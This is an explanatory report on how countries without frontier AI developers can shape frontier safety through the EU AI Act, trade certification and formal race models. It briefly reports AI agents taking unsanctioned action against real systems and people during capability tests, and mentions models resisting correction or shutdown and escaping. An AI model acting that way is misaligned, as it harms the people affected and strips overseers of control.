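# How jurisdictions behind the AI frontier influence global safety outcomes

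## Which jurisdictions are behind the frontier and how they can affect its risks

A few companies, mostly American and some Chinese, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Policy writers call these models and their developers the frontier. Governments worry most that the models could help people build biological or chemical weapons, break into computer systems, or resist correction or shutdown, and these risks spread with the models. Most governments therefore face risks that originate with companies in another country.

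A government behind the frontier, such as Brazil's or Germany's, may want frontier models to be safer. No company on its territory trains one, so it has no training run to license or frontier developer to tax. But it has consumers, public contracts and courts, and perhaps cheap electricity or factories that the chip industry needs. Which of these, if any, can change how a developer in California trains, tests and guards a model?

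### Who counts as a follower

A follower jurisdiction is a country or bloc whose developers do not train frontier models. Some are near followers, whose best models trail by months and who are trying to close the gap. China is the main example. Others are middle powers, which have a market, a regulator, a supply industry or diplomatic influence that developers must take into account. These include the European Union, Japan and Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The remaining countries mainly use models developed elsewhere, and losing their business would have little effect on a developer.

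Wealth is one way to classify these jurisdictions. In AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), the policy analyst Anton Leicht offers the G20 without the United States and China as a shorthand for the middle powers, and expects low-income countries to have particularly little leverage. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) decided against a test of wealth. They point out that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample, and that Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. That is a fair reason to study those laws but a weaker reason to expect results from them, since a developer has little reason to alter a model in response to a Kenyan draft bill unless losing the Kenyan market would hurt its business.

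Which jurisdictions count as being at the frontier also depends on the test used. Schwab and colleagues use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They count a jurisdiction as hosting a frontier developer if a company headquartered there has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI. According to published estimates up to July 2026, neither France's Mistral AI nor Canada's Cohere had reached that level, so both countries count as middle powers on this test.

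The group of countries is larger when judged by the measured ability of their models. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, written when OpenAI's GPT-5 led the field, lists seven countries with models in the top 200: the United States, China, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel. The top 200 is a low bar, though. Stanford HAI instead counts notable models, and for 2025 it attributes 50 to the United States, 30 to China, five to South Korea, and one each to the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Hong Kong.

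Whether China counts as behind the frontier depends on the definition. Schwab and colleagues treat it as one of the two countries that build frontier models and leave it out of their sample, but its models are some months behind the best American ones. For questions about risk, it is more useful to treat China as a follower, because unlike France, it is a close enough rival that it can give the United States a reason to hurry.

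The United Kingdom is among the twenty middle-power jurisdictions, even though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. That makes sense only if DeepMind counts as part of its American parent, as it does in Stanford HAI's tally by organisation. British law can cover DeepMind's premises and staff, which gives the UK more legal power over a frontier developer than France or Canada has. But it does not cover most of what Google does with the models afterwards.

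Any fixed compute threshold will also become outdated. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If the largest training runs keep pace, they will grow tenfold in roughly two years, and a threshold that covered only frontier models when legislators set it will soon cover models well behind the frontier.

### Three channels

Regulation is the most direct channel. A government sets conditions for offering a model to its residents, and a developer who wants those customers has to meet them. The EU's AI Act is the leading example. Few other jurisdictions impose duties concerning the model itself, and Schwab and colleagues found none in their sample outside the EU that legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

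A jurisdiction behind the frontier can affect the risks of frontier AI by using models developed elsewhere. Revenue from its customers can pay for the next model, and every new deployment is another place where a model can fail or someone can misuse it. Large buyers can also ask for safeguards in their contracts. AI use can be widespread even where development lags, as in the United Arab Emirates. According to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), 70.1 percent of the country's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 31.3 percent in the United States. But the country has only about eleven million inhabitants, so it still has far fewer users than the United States.

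The third channel is competition. A follower that is catching up may lead frontier developers, or the government that oversees them, to give up caution for speed, even if the follower never regulates anyone. Leicht, writing for AI Frontiers, describes Washington and Beijing rethinking export controls, military procurement, copyright and liability rules to win the race. Of these, liability rules bear most clearly on safety. If American legislators shielded developers from lawsuits out of fear of Chinese models, competition from China would have weakened a safeguard in the United States.

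Middle powers have a smaller part in the race, but they can add money, sites or components to one side. According to Chatham House, the London policy institute, the sources of their standing include semiconductor manufacturing, affordable energy and leadership in regulation. It says they can specialise, align with a larger power, share resources or hedge. A government that aligns may gain access to models and chips while strengthening one of the racers. The effect on safety then depends on what that racer does with the help.

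### What a developer can do about a strict rule

Suppose a middle power requires every developer to test a model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and to fix what the tests reveal, before release. A developer has four main answers:

- **Comply everywhere.** It tests and repairs the one model that it sells all over the world.
- **Split.** It gives the strict market a separate version, or separate paperwork, and leaves everything else alone.
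- **Withhold.** It launches late in that market, or never.
- **Relocate.** It moves the regulated activity, such as an office, a training run or the company's legal seat, to a place with weaker rules.

A company can combine these responses, and it can also lobby against the rule or break it and risk the penalty. Only the first of these responses reliably extends a safety measure to people outside the strict market.

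Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that firms can limit compliance with AI rules to one jurisdiction more easily than they could with privacy rules. Firms rebuilt their data pipelines and storage to comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and then had no economic reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. A trained model can stay identical in every country while the risk assessments and disclosures around it vary. They also report the opposite view, that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market is expensive enough to make the Code a global baseline for its signatories. The two views partly concern different duties. Firms can inexpensively limit disclosures to Europe, but limiting a change in training to Europe is expensive, and there is little point in protecting a model's weights (the trained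 parameters, which a thief could copy) only there.

That difference is a good guide to what should count as a safety outcome. Changes in how a developer trains, tests, secures or internally uses a model count for more than changes in the documents that accompany it. Internal use is included because a model can cause harm before its release. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests; the institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. Documents still have some value, because a duty to file test results can push a company to run tests it would have skipped, and a regulator can do little without information. But a new document alone doesn't show that a developer has changed its practices.

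Regulated activity can move to places with weaker rules, which cancels part of a rule's effect. Economists call this leakage. Most jurisdictions behind the frontier have very little frontier AI activity to lose. Stanford HAI counted two notable models from Europe in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. A middle power would mostly lose product launches, start-ups that incorporate abroad, and data centres built across a border. Those losses may cost it jobs and tax revenue, but they make the frontier more dangerous only if the activity that leaves would have been safer at home and grows large enough to affect global risk. China is an exception because it has near-frontier developers who could move.

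### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose AI models, meaning models able to perform a wide range of tasks, apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Offering the model through a download, a cloud service or an application counts as placing it on the market. Moving its headquarters would not free a developer from these duties unless it also withheld the model from the EU. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. That is roughly the scale of a one-billion-parameter model trained on a large dataset, far below the frontier. A company that modifies someone else's model legally becomes its provider only if the modification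 uses more than a third of the original training compute.

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives all providers four basic duties, mostly to produce documents: a technical file for regulators, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training content. Providers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, can be exempt from the first two if the model's licence is free and open-source.

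The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, a tier for the most capable models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong to this tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold and adjust the threshold as technology changes. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it, and may argue that the model should not be in this tier. Open-weight models in this tier get no exemption.

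This part of the Act bears more directly on safety outcomes. *Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the legal text, requires providers to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks (including risks from development), report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. It is less clear whether these duties cover internal use. The Act's definition leaves out models in research or prototyping before they reach the market, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that the exemption for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. It is doubtful how much power that gives the EU over a model that a company runs only inside its American offices and never offers in Europe.

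The Code of Practice turns these duties into specific steps. It is voluntary, and companies can follow it to demonstrate compliance. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, and its safety and security chapter is for the systemic-risk tier. Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, while Meta refused, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Cohere among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The list does not include Alibaba or DeepSeek, two of China's best-known developers. Companies that do not sign are still bound by the Act and must show that they comply in some other adequate way.

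The maximum fine is 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) estimates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that this would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. He also gives a lower limit of 1 percent for firms that withhold information or access to a model, but the European Commission's *Article 101* applies the same 3 percent limit to those failures. The AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces the rules, can also demand documents, evaluate models itself and ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market, though the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that it prefers to start with technical talks.

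The main dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the deadline for older models from Wilson Sonsini:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains power to enforce them |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for high-risk uses that the Act lists |
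| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The last two dates come from an amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026. High-risk systems are applications in sensitive settings, such as hiring, or in products that already have to meet EU safety law. The legislators postponed the rules for these systems because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would apply them. According to Schwab and colleagues, Leicht takes repeated delay as one sign that the Act has faltered. The 2026 postponement only weakly supports that view with respect to frontier AI, because it did not change model developers' duties, and the Commission's power to enforce those duties began on schedule, six days after the amendment took effect.

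## When a strict rule spreads, stays local or drives activity away: the theory

The EU can now fine a developer that sells a frontier model in Europe without meeting the AI Act's duties. Cost mostly determines whether the same developer also takes more care with the models it sells in the United States or India. The best-known account of how European rules spread is legal scholar Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect*, the title of both a 2012 article and a 2020 book. The effect is de facto when companies apply EU rules outside Europe even though no law there requires it, and de jure when other governments copy the rules. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* lists extraterritorial application as another kind, in which EU law itself binds foreign companies. That kind alone may do little for people outside Europe, since a developer can respond by following the EU rules only for the models it sells in Europe.

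### Bradford's conditions and frontier models

Bradford expects a de facto effect when five conditions hold: a large market, a regulator with the capacity to write and enforce good rules, strict standards, a target that cannot easily move away, and a product that companies cannot cheaply divide between markets.

The EU meets the condition of market size, with 450 million consumers (Christoph, 2026, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*). Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, put its share of worldwide AI spending at 5 to 20 percent. They add that a few multinational companies dominate the industry, which helps rules spread because rivals that all adopt the same policy don't lose business to one another. But a developer that lacks the computing power to serve all its customers would lose less by leaving the EU, since it could sell the same capacity elsewhere.

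Regulatory capacity is only partly in place. The AI Office has legal powers and can impose large fines, but it also needs technical skill. Christoph writes that methods for evaluating models are advancing faster than the standards that would make results comparable, and that qualified outside evaluators are scarce. Unclear rules also raise companies' costs, because companies have to guess what will satisfy the regulator.

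A rule's strictness matters only relative to what developers must do, or already choose to do, elsewhere. California's Senate Bill 53 binds some of the same companies as the EU's AI Act. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and colleagues (2026), who found that the Californian duties concern "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", which have no direct counterpart in the EU's law. Neither law is simply stricter than the other. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, also finds the AI Act largely procedural and open-ended, which leaves much of its strictness to the officials who apply it. Crum reports that objections from Washington and from European companies led the Commission to consider pausing the Act's implementation.

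Consumers rarely move to escape a rule. As Siegmann and Anderljung put it, people do not leave the EU because a restaurant raises its prices. Few will leave over a chatbot either, although some may disguise their location to use a foreign version. Business customers are more mobile, since a company can move an operation abroad if the rules make its tools too expensive. Developers are more mobile still, and most already train their models outside Europe. The condition that a rule's targets stay put therefore holds for rules about sales to Europeans but not for rules about training runs.

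### The developer's choice in numbers

The last condition, that the product is hard to divide, determines whether a company that stays in the strict market also changes what it does elsewhere. As an invented example, suppose a developer earns a profit of 20 in the strict market before compliance costs. Complying worldwide would cost it 6. Complying only in the strict market would cost 4, plus the cost of maintaining two versions. The table shows the profit left under each option.

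| Invented case | Comply worldwide | Split | Withhold | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting costs 5 | 20 − 6 = 14 | 20 − 4 − 5 = 11 | 0 | Comply worldwide |
| Splitting costs 1 | 20 − 6 = 14 | 20 − 4 − 1 = 15 | 0 | Split |
| Compliance costs 25 worldwide, or 21 locally plus 1 for splitting | 20 − 25 = −5 | 20 − 21 − 1 = −2 | 0 | Withhold |

With the original compliance costs, the developer is indifferent when splitting costs 2, which is the extra cost of extending compliance to the rest of the world (6 minus 4). Anything that changes this extra cost can change the developer's choice. If foreign customers dislike the compliant version, perhaps because it refuses more requests, lost sales raise the extra cost. If they see compliance as a sign of quality, the extra cost can fall below zero, and the developer will then comply everywhere even if splitting is free. Siegmann and Anderljung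 give the example of the CE mark, the EU's product safety label, which buyers in Australia and New Zealand take as a sign of quality.

Growth elsewhere can weaken the strict market's influence. Suppose the rest of the world triples, and the extra cost of complying there rises from 2 to 6. Worldwide compliance now costs 10 and leaves a profit of 10, while splitting at a cost of 5 still leaves 11, so the developer splits even though nothing has changed in the strict market.

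If a small market yields a profit of 3 instead of 20, the developer withholds the product in all three cases. But a small country that copies a rule the developer already follows for Europe adds almost nothing to the developer's costs, so copying is safer than writing its own strict rule. This is one reason to expect de jure spread to follow de facto spread.

### Can a developer divide a frontier model?

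Siegmann and Anderljung describe splitting as a fork in the production process. An early fork, such as using different training data, forces a company to build two models and pay twice for the most expensive step. A late fork requires only superficial changes, as when Tesla used a software update to reduce the functions of its driver-assistance system in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

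Schwab and colleagues report two opposing views on dividing compliance by jurisdiction. An April 2026 article by Christoph argues that splitting costs developers little because only the paperwork varies. He makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model itself, but argues that even then the EU can influence practice only if it specifies those changes early enough. An article by Iradukunda for the ILINA Program, a research group concerned with AI safety in the Global South, argues instead that the Code of Practice becomes a global baseline. It holds that the Code's safety measures already apply to the model throughout, whereas Christoph treats changes to the model as a future possibility.

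The two agree on the mechanism and disagree about how much of the Code requires an early fork. Its duties, and those of the Act, differ widely in this respect:

| Duty | Can a developer confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Technical files and incident reports for the AI Office | Yes, cheaply, because only the documents differ |
| Public summary of training content | No, because anyone can read it, but it need not change the model |
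| Tests for dangerous abilities | Confining them saves nothing if the same model is on sale everywhere |
| Choosing or filtering training data | Only by training a second model |
| Further training to make the model refuse dangerous requests | Yes, at moderate cost, by keeping two versions |
| Filters on requests and answers | Yes, cheaply, by checking where the user is |
| Protecting the model's weights | Not usefully, because a thief can take the least protected copy |

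Christoph is right about the documents, and Iradukunda is right about training data, testing and security. But varying a measure between jurisdictions is not always expensive, even when the measure acts on the model. Developers routinely adjust a finished model with a little further training, at a small fraction of the original cost, and they can add filters without changing the model. Many safeguards against misuse work in these ways, so a European rule is least likely to create Iradukunda's global baseline when it restricts what users can do.

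Testing can have effects abroad even if a company files the report only in Brussels. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a company which finds a fault while testing to meet European rules may feel compelled to fix it everywhere, especially if an American court could later ask why it did nothing. They add that a company might instead separate its products so that European findings do not apply elsewhere. It is hard to argue that the findings do not apply when the products share a single model.

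Staff costs have the opposite effect. A test is a one-off expense, but the cost of human review grows with the number of users. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 report that Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators. A duty to have people monitor a model's use would cost far more worldwide than in Europe alone, so companies would have good reason to keep it local.

Documents can also spread if reusing them takes less work than writing new ones. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph proposes a standard summary for every evaluation, stating which model version the testers examined, how much access they had and what methods they used. A regulator in Tokyo could then rely on a report written for Brussels. If the AI Office accepts reports in any form, he expects companies to prepare a different package for each country. He thinks the approach will appeal most to countries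 that import AI, since those with industrial ambitions may prefer their own system. A shared format would help regulators abroad see what a developer had tested, but it would not by itself make the model safer.

### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted

Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecast in August 2022, from the Commission's draft of April 2021. That draft had no separate duties for general-purpose models and dealt mainly with high-risk applications. They concluded that both kinds of Brussels effect were likely for parts of the law:

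| Subject | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices and other products under EU safety law | De facto effect likely | Companies tend to sell one product worldwide, and repeating safety studies is expensive |
| General-purpose models | De facto effect likely for some | Depends on whether the Act covers them, on the market for high-risk uses and on whether compliance requires an early fork |
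| Notices that a user is dealing with AI | De facto effect likely for some, but weak | Notices are cheap to add and equally cheap to confine to Europe |
| Credit scoring and most government uses | De facto effect unlikely | These markets are already regional |
| Banned uses | De facto effect mostly unlikely | Companies can simply not offer them in Europe |
| Laws in other countries | Copying likely in part, more so in China than in the United States | China has often borrowed from EU law, while Washington rarely has |

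One of the conditions for general-purpose models has since been met, because the final Act covers them. The paper also warned that some companies might launch in other markets first, and predicted that research would move out of the EU if the law regulated it directly.

Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act*, a rival forecast from the same year, summarised a longer report by Alex Engler. According to Crum, Engler expected the Act to affect companies and governments abroad, but he also expected some companies to be much better able than others to avoid the requirements, separate their European operations or lobby for lenient enforcement. The two forecasts differ mainly in degree, so a few examples of worldwide compliance would not show which was more accurate.

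The prediction about other countries' laws is even harder to check because, as Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledge, two governments may write similar rules in response to the same problem. Crum offers an alternative to the Brussels effect called experimentalist governance, in which governments try different rules under uncertainty, watch one another's results and borrow selectively. If Crum is right, the EU will also borrow from others, and a partial resemblance between laws will be weak evidence of who influenced whom.

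### Leakage and the point at which a rule applies

The theory of leakage comes from environmental economics. According to the pollution haven hypothesis, free trade encourages polluting industries to move to countries with weak environmental rules. A factory owner compares the cost of a cleaner process at home with the cost of producing abroad and shipping the goods back. Production can also shift without any factory moving, when foreign competitors with lower costs take customers from the regulated factory.

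Economists calculate the leakage rate by dividing the rise in pollution abroad by the fall at home. If a rule removes 10 tonnes at home and 4 tonnes appear abroad, the rate is 40 percent. It exceeds 100 percent when foreign factories pollute so much more than domestic ones that total pollution rises. Actual leakage varies between industries, but in theory it is more likely when costs differ greatly between jurisdictions, relocation is cheap and trade is easy.

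AI training has some of these features. A developer can train a model in one country and serve it to customers in another almost instantly, though data centres are slow to build and staff may not want to move. A country that required a licence for every large training run within its borders would therefore risk losing those runs. Governments that fear such losses can weaken their rules before any company moves. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, warn of a race to the bottom among states that hope lax regulation will give their companies an advantage.

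A rule about sales, such as the AI Act's, avoids much of this problem, since a developer that still wants French customers can't escape it by moving its training run from France to Texas. But the approach leaves a gap, because a company may use a model for months to write code or conduct research before offering it to the public. During that time, staff could misuse the model, a thief could copy it, or the model could act against its developer's instructions. If the company never offers the model in Europe, a rule triggered by placing it on the European market may never apply. For a model the company does intend to sell there, lawyers dispute how far the Act covers internal testing before release.

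Such a rule can even widen the gap. It raises the cost of selling a model but not of training one. A developer that profits from using its best model internally, for example to build the next one, may then keep it off the strict market for longer. Europeans would still face the risk that the model is stolen or escapes.

Trager and colleagues argue that regulation may need to cover development as well as deployment, since it may be impossible to prevent all unauthorised use of a model once it exists. Training also takes far more computing power than running a model, so it is easier to control. A middle power has no frontier training runs on its territory, so it can influence training only through something that the developer or the developer's government wants from it.

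### Making market access depend on the exporter's home rules

Trager and colleagues propose using trade for this purpose. States would found an International AI Organization, which would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies. To be certified, a country would need suitable laws and the ability to enforce them. Members would refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified countries or rely on such AI anywhere in their supply chains. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.

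This would give a developer less reason to move. In the invented example, moving to a country without rules might save it the 6 that worldwide compliance costs, but it would lose a market worth 20. The standards could also cover training and internal use, because the developer's home regulator would enforce them. States normally have to act together to achieve enforcement, but here each member would have to enforce the import ban to keep its own certificate, so members would have to act together to stop enforcing it.

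Aviation already works partly this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet International Civil Aviation Organization standards, and can bar the airlines of countries that do not from operating in the United States. Trager and colleagues also cite a study of international treaties, which found that agreements with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their intended effects.

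Software is harder to stop at a border than aircraft, though, and Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to develop further to deal with it. Their proposal also leaves out military and intelligence systems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) envisages closer inspection by an international agency whose auditors might eventually enter data centres to run tests. Trager and colleagues leave contact with companies to national regulators, partly because states with frontier developers fear that inspectors would pass on their secrets.

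The greatest difficulty for middle powers is that the country most in need of certification may be the United States. If it refused to join, members would have to abandon their own rule or give up American models, which include many of the best. Giving them up would reduce developers' revenue, but members' companies might fall behind foreign competitors. The threat to exclude American models is believable only if members have good substitutes or can bear the loss for longer than the developers can. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group of states and expanding later. This would make agreement easier, but a small group also has a smaller market to withhold.

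## Formal models of a race between a leader and a follower

Economists and political scientists model the competition between a leader and a follower as a race in which taking precautions slows a side down. They specify each side's goals and options, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where neither side would gain by changing only its own. The results follow from the models' assumptions, so experiments and company records are needed to test whether real people and companies behave this way.

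### How a leader's lead affects its safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that several later papers extend. Teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to that team's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts every team equally.

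Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its enmity, so a team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, while for a team with enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Taking full precautions lowers a project's score by one unit, so a difference in capability corresponds to a lead in time. For example, if full precautions would delay a project by ten months, a capability difference of 0.2 is a two-month lead.

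Suppose two teams know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by d and chooses safety s, and the follower has enmity e. The follower can concede, in which case the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower expects (1 − e) × s. Or it can undercut the leader. To win, it must choose a safety level just below s − d, so that is roughly what it expects to get. It is indifferent when

s − d = (1 − e) × s, which gives s = d / e.

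The leader chooses a safety level of d / e, or full safety if d is at least as large as e. If it took more precautions, the follower would gain by cutting its own and overtaking. If it took fewer, it would run extra risk in a race it would win anyway. Armstrong and colleagues state the same formula.

| Capability difference | Follower's enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff if it concedes | Follower's payoff if it undercuts |
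|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 × 0.2 = 0 | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 |

Doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent. A later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), confirms the leader's safety level and adds the follower's, which is (1 − e) × d / e. In the ten-month example, if the leader is two months ahead and the follower's enmity is 0.5, the leader plans four months of precautions and the follower plans two. The leader can't add a fifth month because the follower would finish first.

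Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity, meaning how much it minds losing to a rival, but their derivation uses only the follower's. A leader that becomes friendlier towards its rival therefore gains no room for precautions unless the rival also minds losing less.

When every team's capability is public, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.5, the paper's formula gives an average chance of disaster of about 42 percent with two teams and 53 percent with three.

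### A follower that gambles

In that model a closer follower is always more dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a closer follower can also make the race less dangerous. In their model, two states advance by chance through three levels of knowledge. In each period a state can wait, or deploy a version of the technology at or below its own level. A version at its own level is more likely to win the race than a lower one, but also more likely to cause a disaster. At the third level, deployment is safe and always works.

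In one numerical example, a deployment at the limit of a state's knowledge has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a deployment one level below that limit has a 1 percent chance. A follower at level one can deploy only at its limit, so any deployment carries the 11 percent risk. If it catches up with a leader at level two, it can still deploy at level one and get the same performance at a 1 percent risk.

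Whether the follower gambles depends on its enmity multiplied by the performance of level-one technology, meaning the chance that an attempt settles the race. There are three cases:

- **Low product.** Both sides wait for level three, and there is no disaster.
- **Middling product.** The follower waits while it is behind. If it catches up, both sides deploy, so shared risk rises.
- **High product.** The follower gambles while it is behind. If it catches up, it switches to a safer version, so shared risk falls.

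A tied state that waits still has an even chance of winning, so deploying early gains it only half the product of enmity and performance. It waits if this gain is no more than the risk of disaster, which sets the boundary of the low case. With a 1 percent risk, both sides wait as long as the product is at most 0.02, for example when enmity is 0.2 and performance is 10 percent.

The two models differ because they make different assumptions about a losing follower. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and a follower that knows it is behind has no better option than to concede. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a follower can win by luck with technology it barely understands, and it would understand that technology better if it caught up. Their result does not mean that every close race is safe. They proved it only for a limited range of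 risks and rates of progress, though their calculations suggest that it holds more widely. They also assume that the two sides settle on the least risky equilibrium.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. In an example with enmity of 0.3, both sides hold back their boldest versions if these carry more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. Below about 17 percent, both deploy them at every stage. In the same example, cutting the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 percent raises the overall chance of disaster from about 4 to about 17 percent. Further cuts reduce the overall risk, because both sides are already as bold as they can be. At higher enmity, states deploy boldly even when the risk is greater, so safety advances are more likely to help.

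A government that funds safety research and shares the results with every competitor could therefore do harm if the advance is just large enough to tempt them to race. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait until they can reduce the danger substantially, or work on a less powerful version of the technology that states might choose instead.

### When rivals learn each other's strength

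Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In their model, the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck through decisiveness, which measures how reliably a better score wins. In their formula, a lead of 0.1 in score gives a 52 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65 percent when it is 6 and 99 percent when it is 50.

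Learning a rival's strength can ease the pressure to cut precautions if the two sides are far apart, but it can lead them to cut precautions if they are close. When decisiveness is high, close races are more dangerous, and it is safer for each side to know only its own strength. When decisiveness is lower, cutting precautions gives less of an advantage, and it is safer for the sides to know each other's strength. In an example with enmity of 0.9, the switch comes at a decisiveness of about 6.

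Mistaken beliefs can start a race too. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production in 1957, when the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly, and by 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. A follower close behind the leader could provoke the same response by overstating what its AI models can do, and tests that outsiders can check would reduce that danger. But if the tests showed that the follower was almost level and the race was highly decisive, publishing the results could make both sides less careful.

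Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. This fits AI better, because companies behind the frontier also release models. Each side then has less reason to be careful, because its own precautions protect it only partly. In one case, neither side knows its capability, enmity is 0.9, and the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's. Both sides then choose a safety level 45 percent lower than they would if only the winner's precautions mattered.

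### Trading technology for restraint

A leader might offer a follower technology in return for a promise to stop racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines this kind of deal, which it bases on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where states receive civilian nuclear help in return for promising not to build weapons. In the paper's model, two states do research that produces useful AI advances by chance. Some unknown number of advances leads to "transformative AI", which brings a large gain to the winner and a loss to the other state. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both.

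Under the deal, the follower stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so its lead stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing. The leader is certain to win and has fewer accidents, while the follower gets new technology without paying for research.

Whether both sides accept a deal depends on how far behind the follower is. In one example, a follower one discovery behind refuses because it has a good chance of winning. At two discoveries, both accept. At three or more, the leader refuses because it will probably win without giving anything up. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It requires high stakes. When they reduced the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the two sides did not reach a deal at any distance, because the leader had too little to fear from a race.

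When ordinary advances are worth little, however, a follower that is far enough behind stops racing, with or without a deal. And if accidents are harmful enough, a leader will share technology even with a follower that is very far behind, just to keep it from doing risky research.

Paying a follower to stop research can fail where sharing technology would work. A follower that stops in return for cash falls further behind, until the leader no longer needs to pay. The follower expects this, so it races from the start. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal. In other cases, only money works. Stafford and Trager also mention letting the follower use a model without learning how it was made, but do not analyse this option. It would seem to have the same weakness as cash, since a country that only rents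 access to a model cannot easily rejoin the race if the leader cuts it off.

Stafford and Trager found that a bargain between the leader and the follower can survive even when one side could cheat unseen. In one version of their model, the leader could not see the follower's research, and in another, the follower could not see the leader's discoveries. Deals held in some cases of each, for example when transformative AI was probably far off. Stafford and Trager don't specify how negotiators would measure a "discovery", and measuring one would be a serious problem in practice.

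### Rivals that can slow down and speed up

In the 2026 models, developers can keep adjusting their speed. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can race, pause and resume at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at a rate β as its rival's capability advances.

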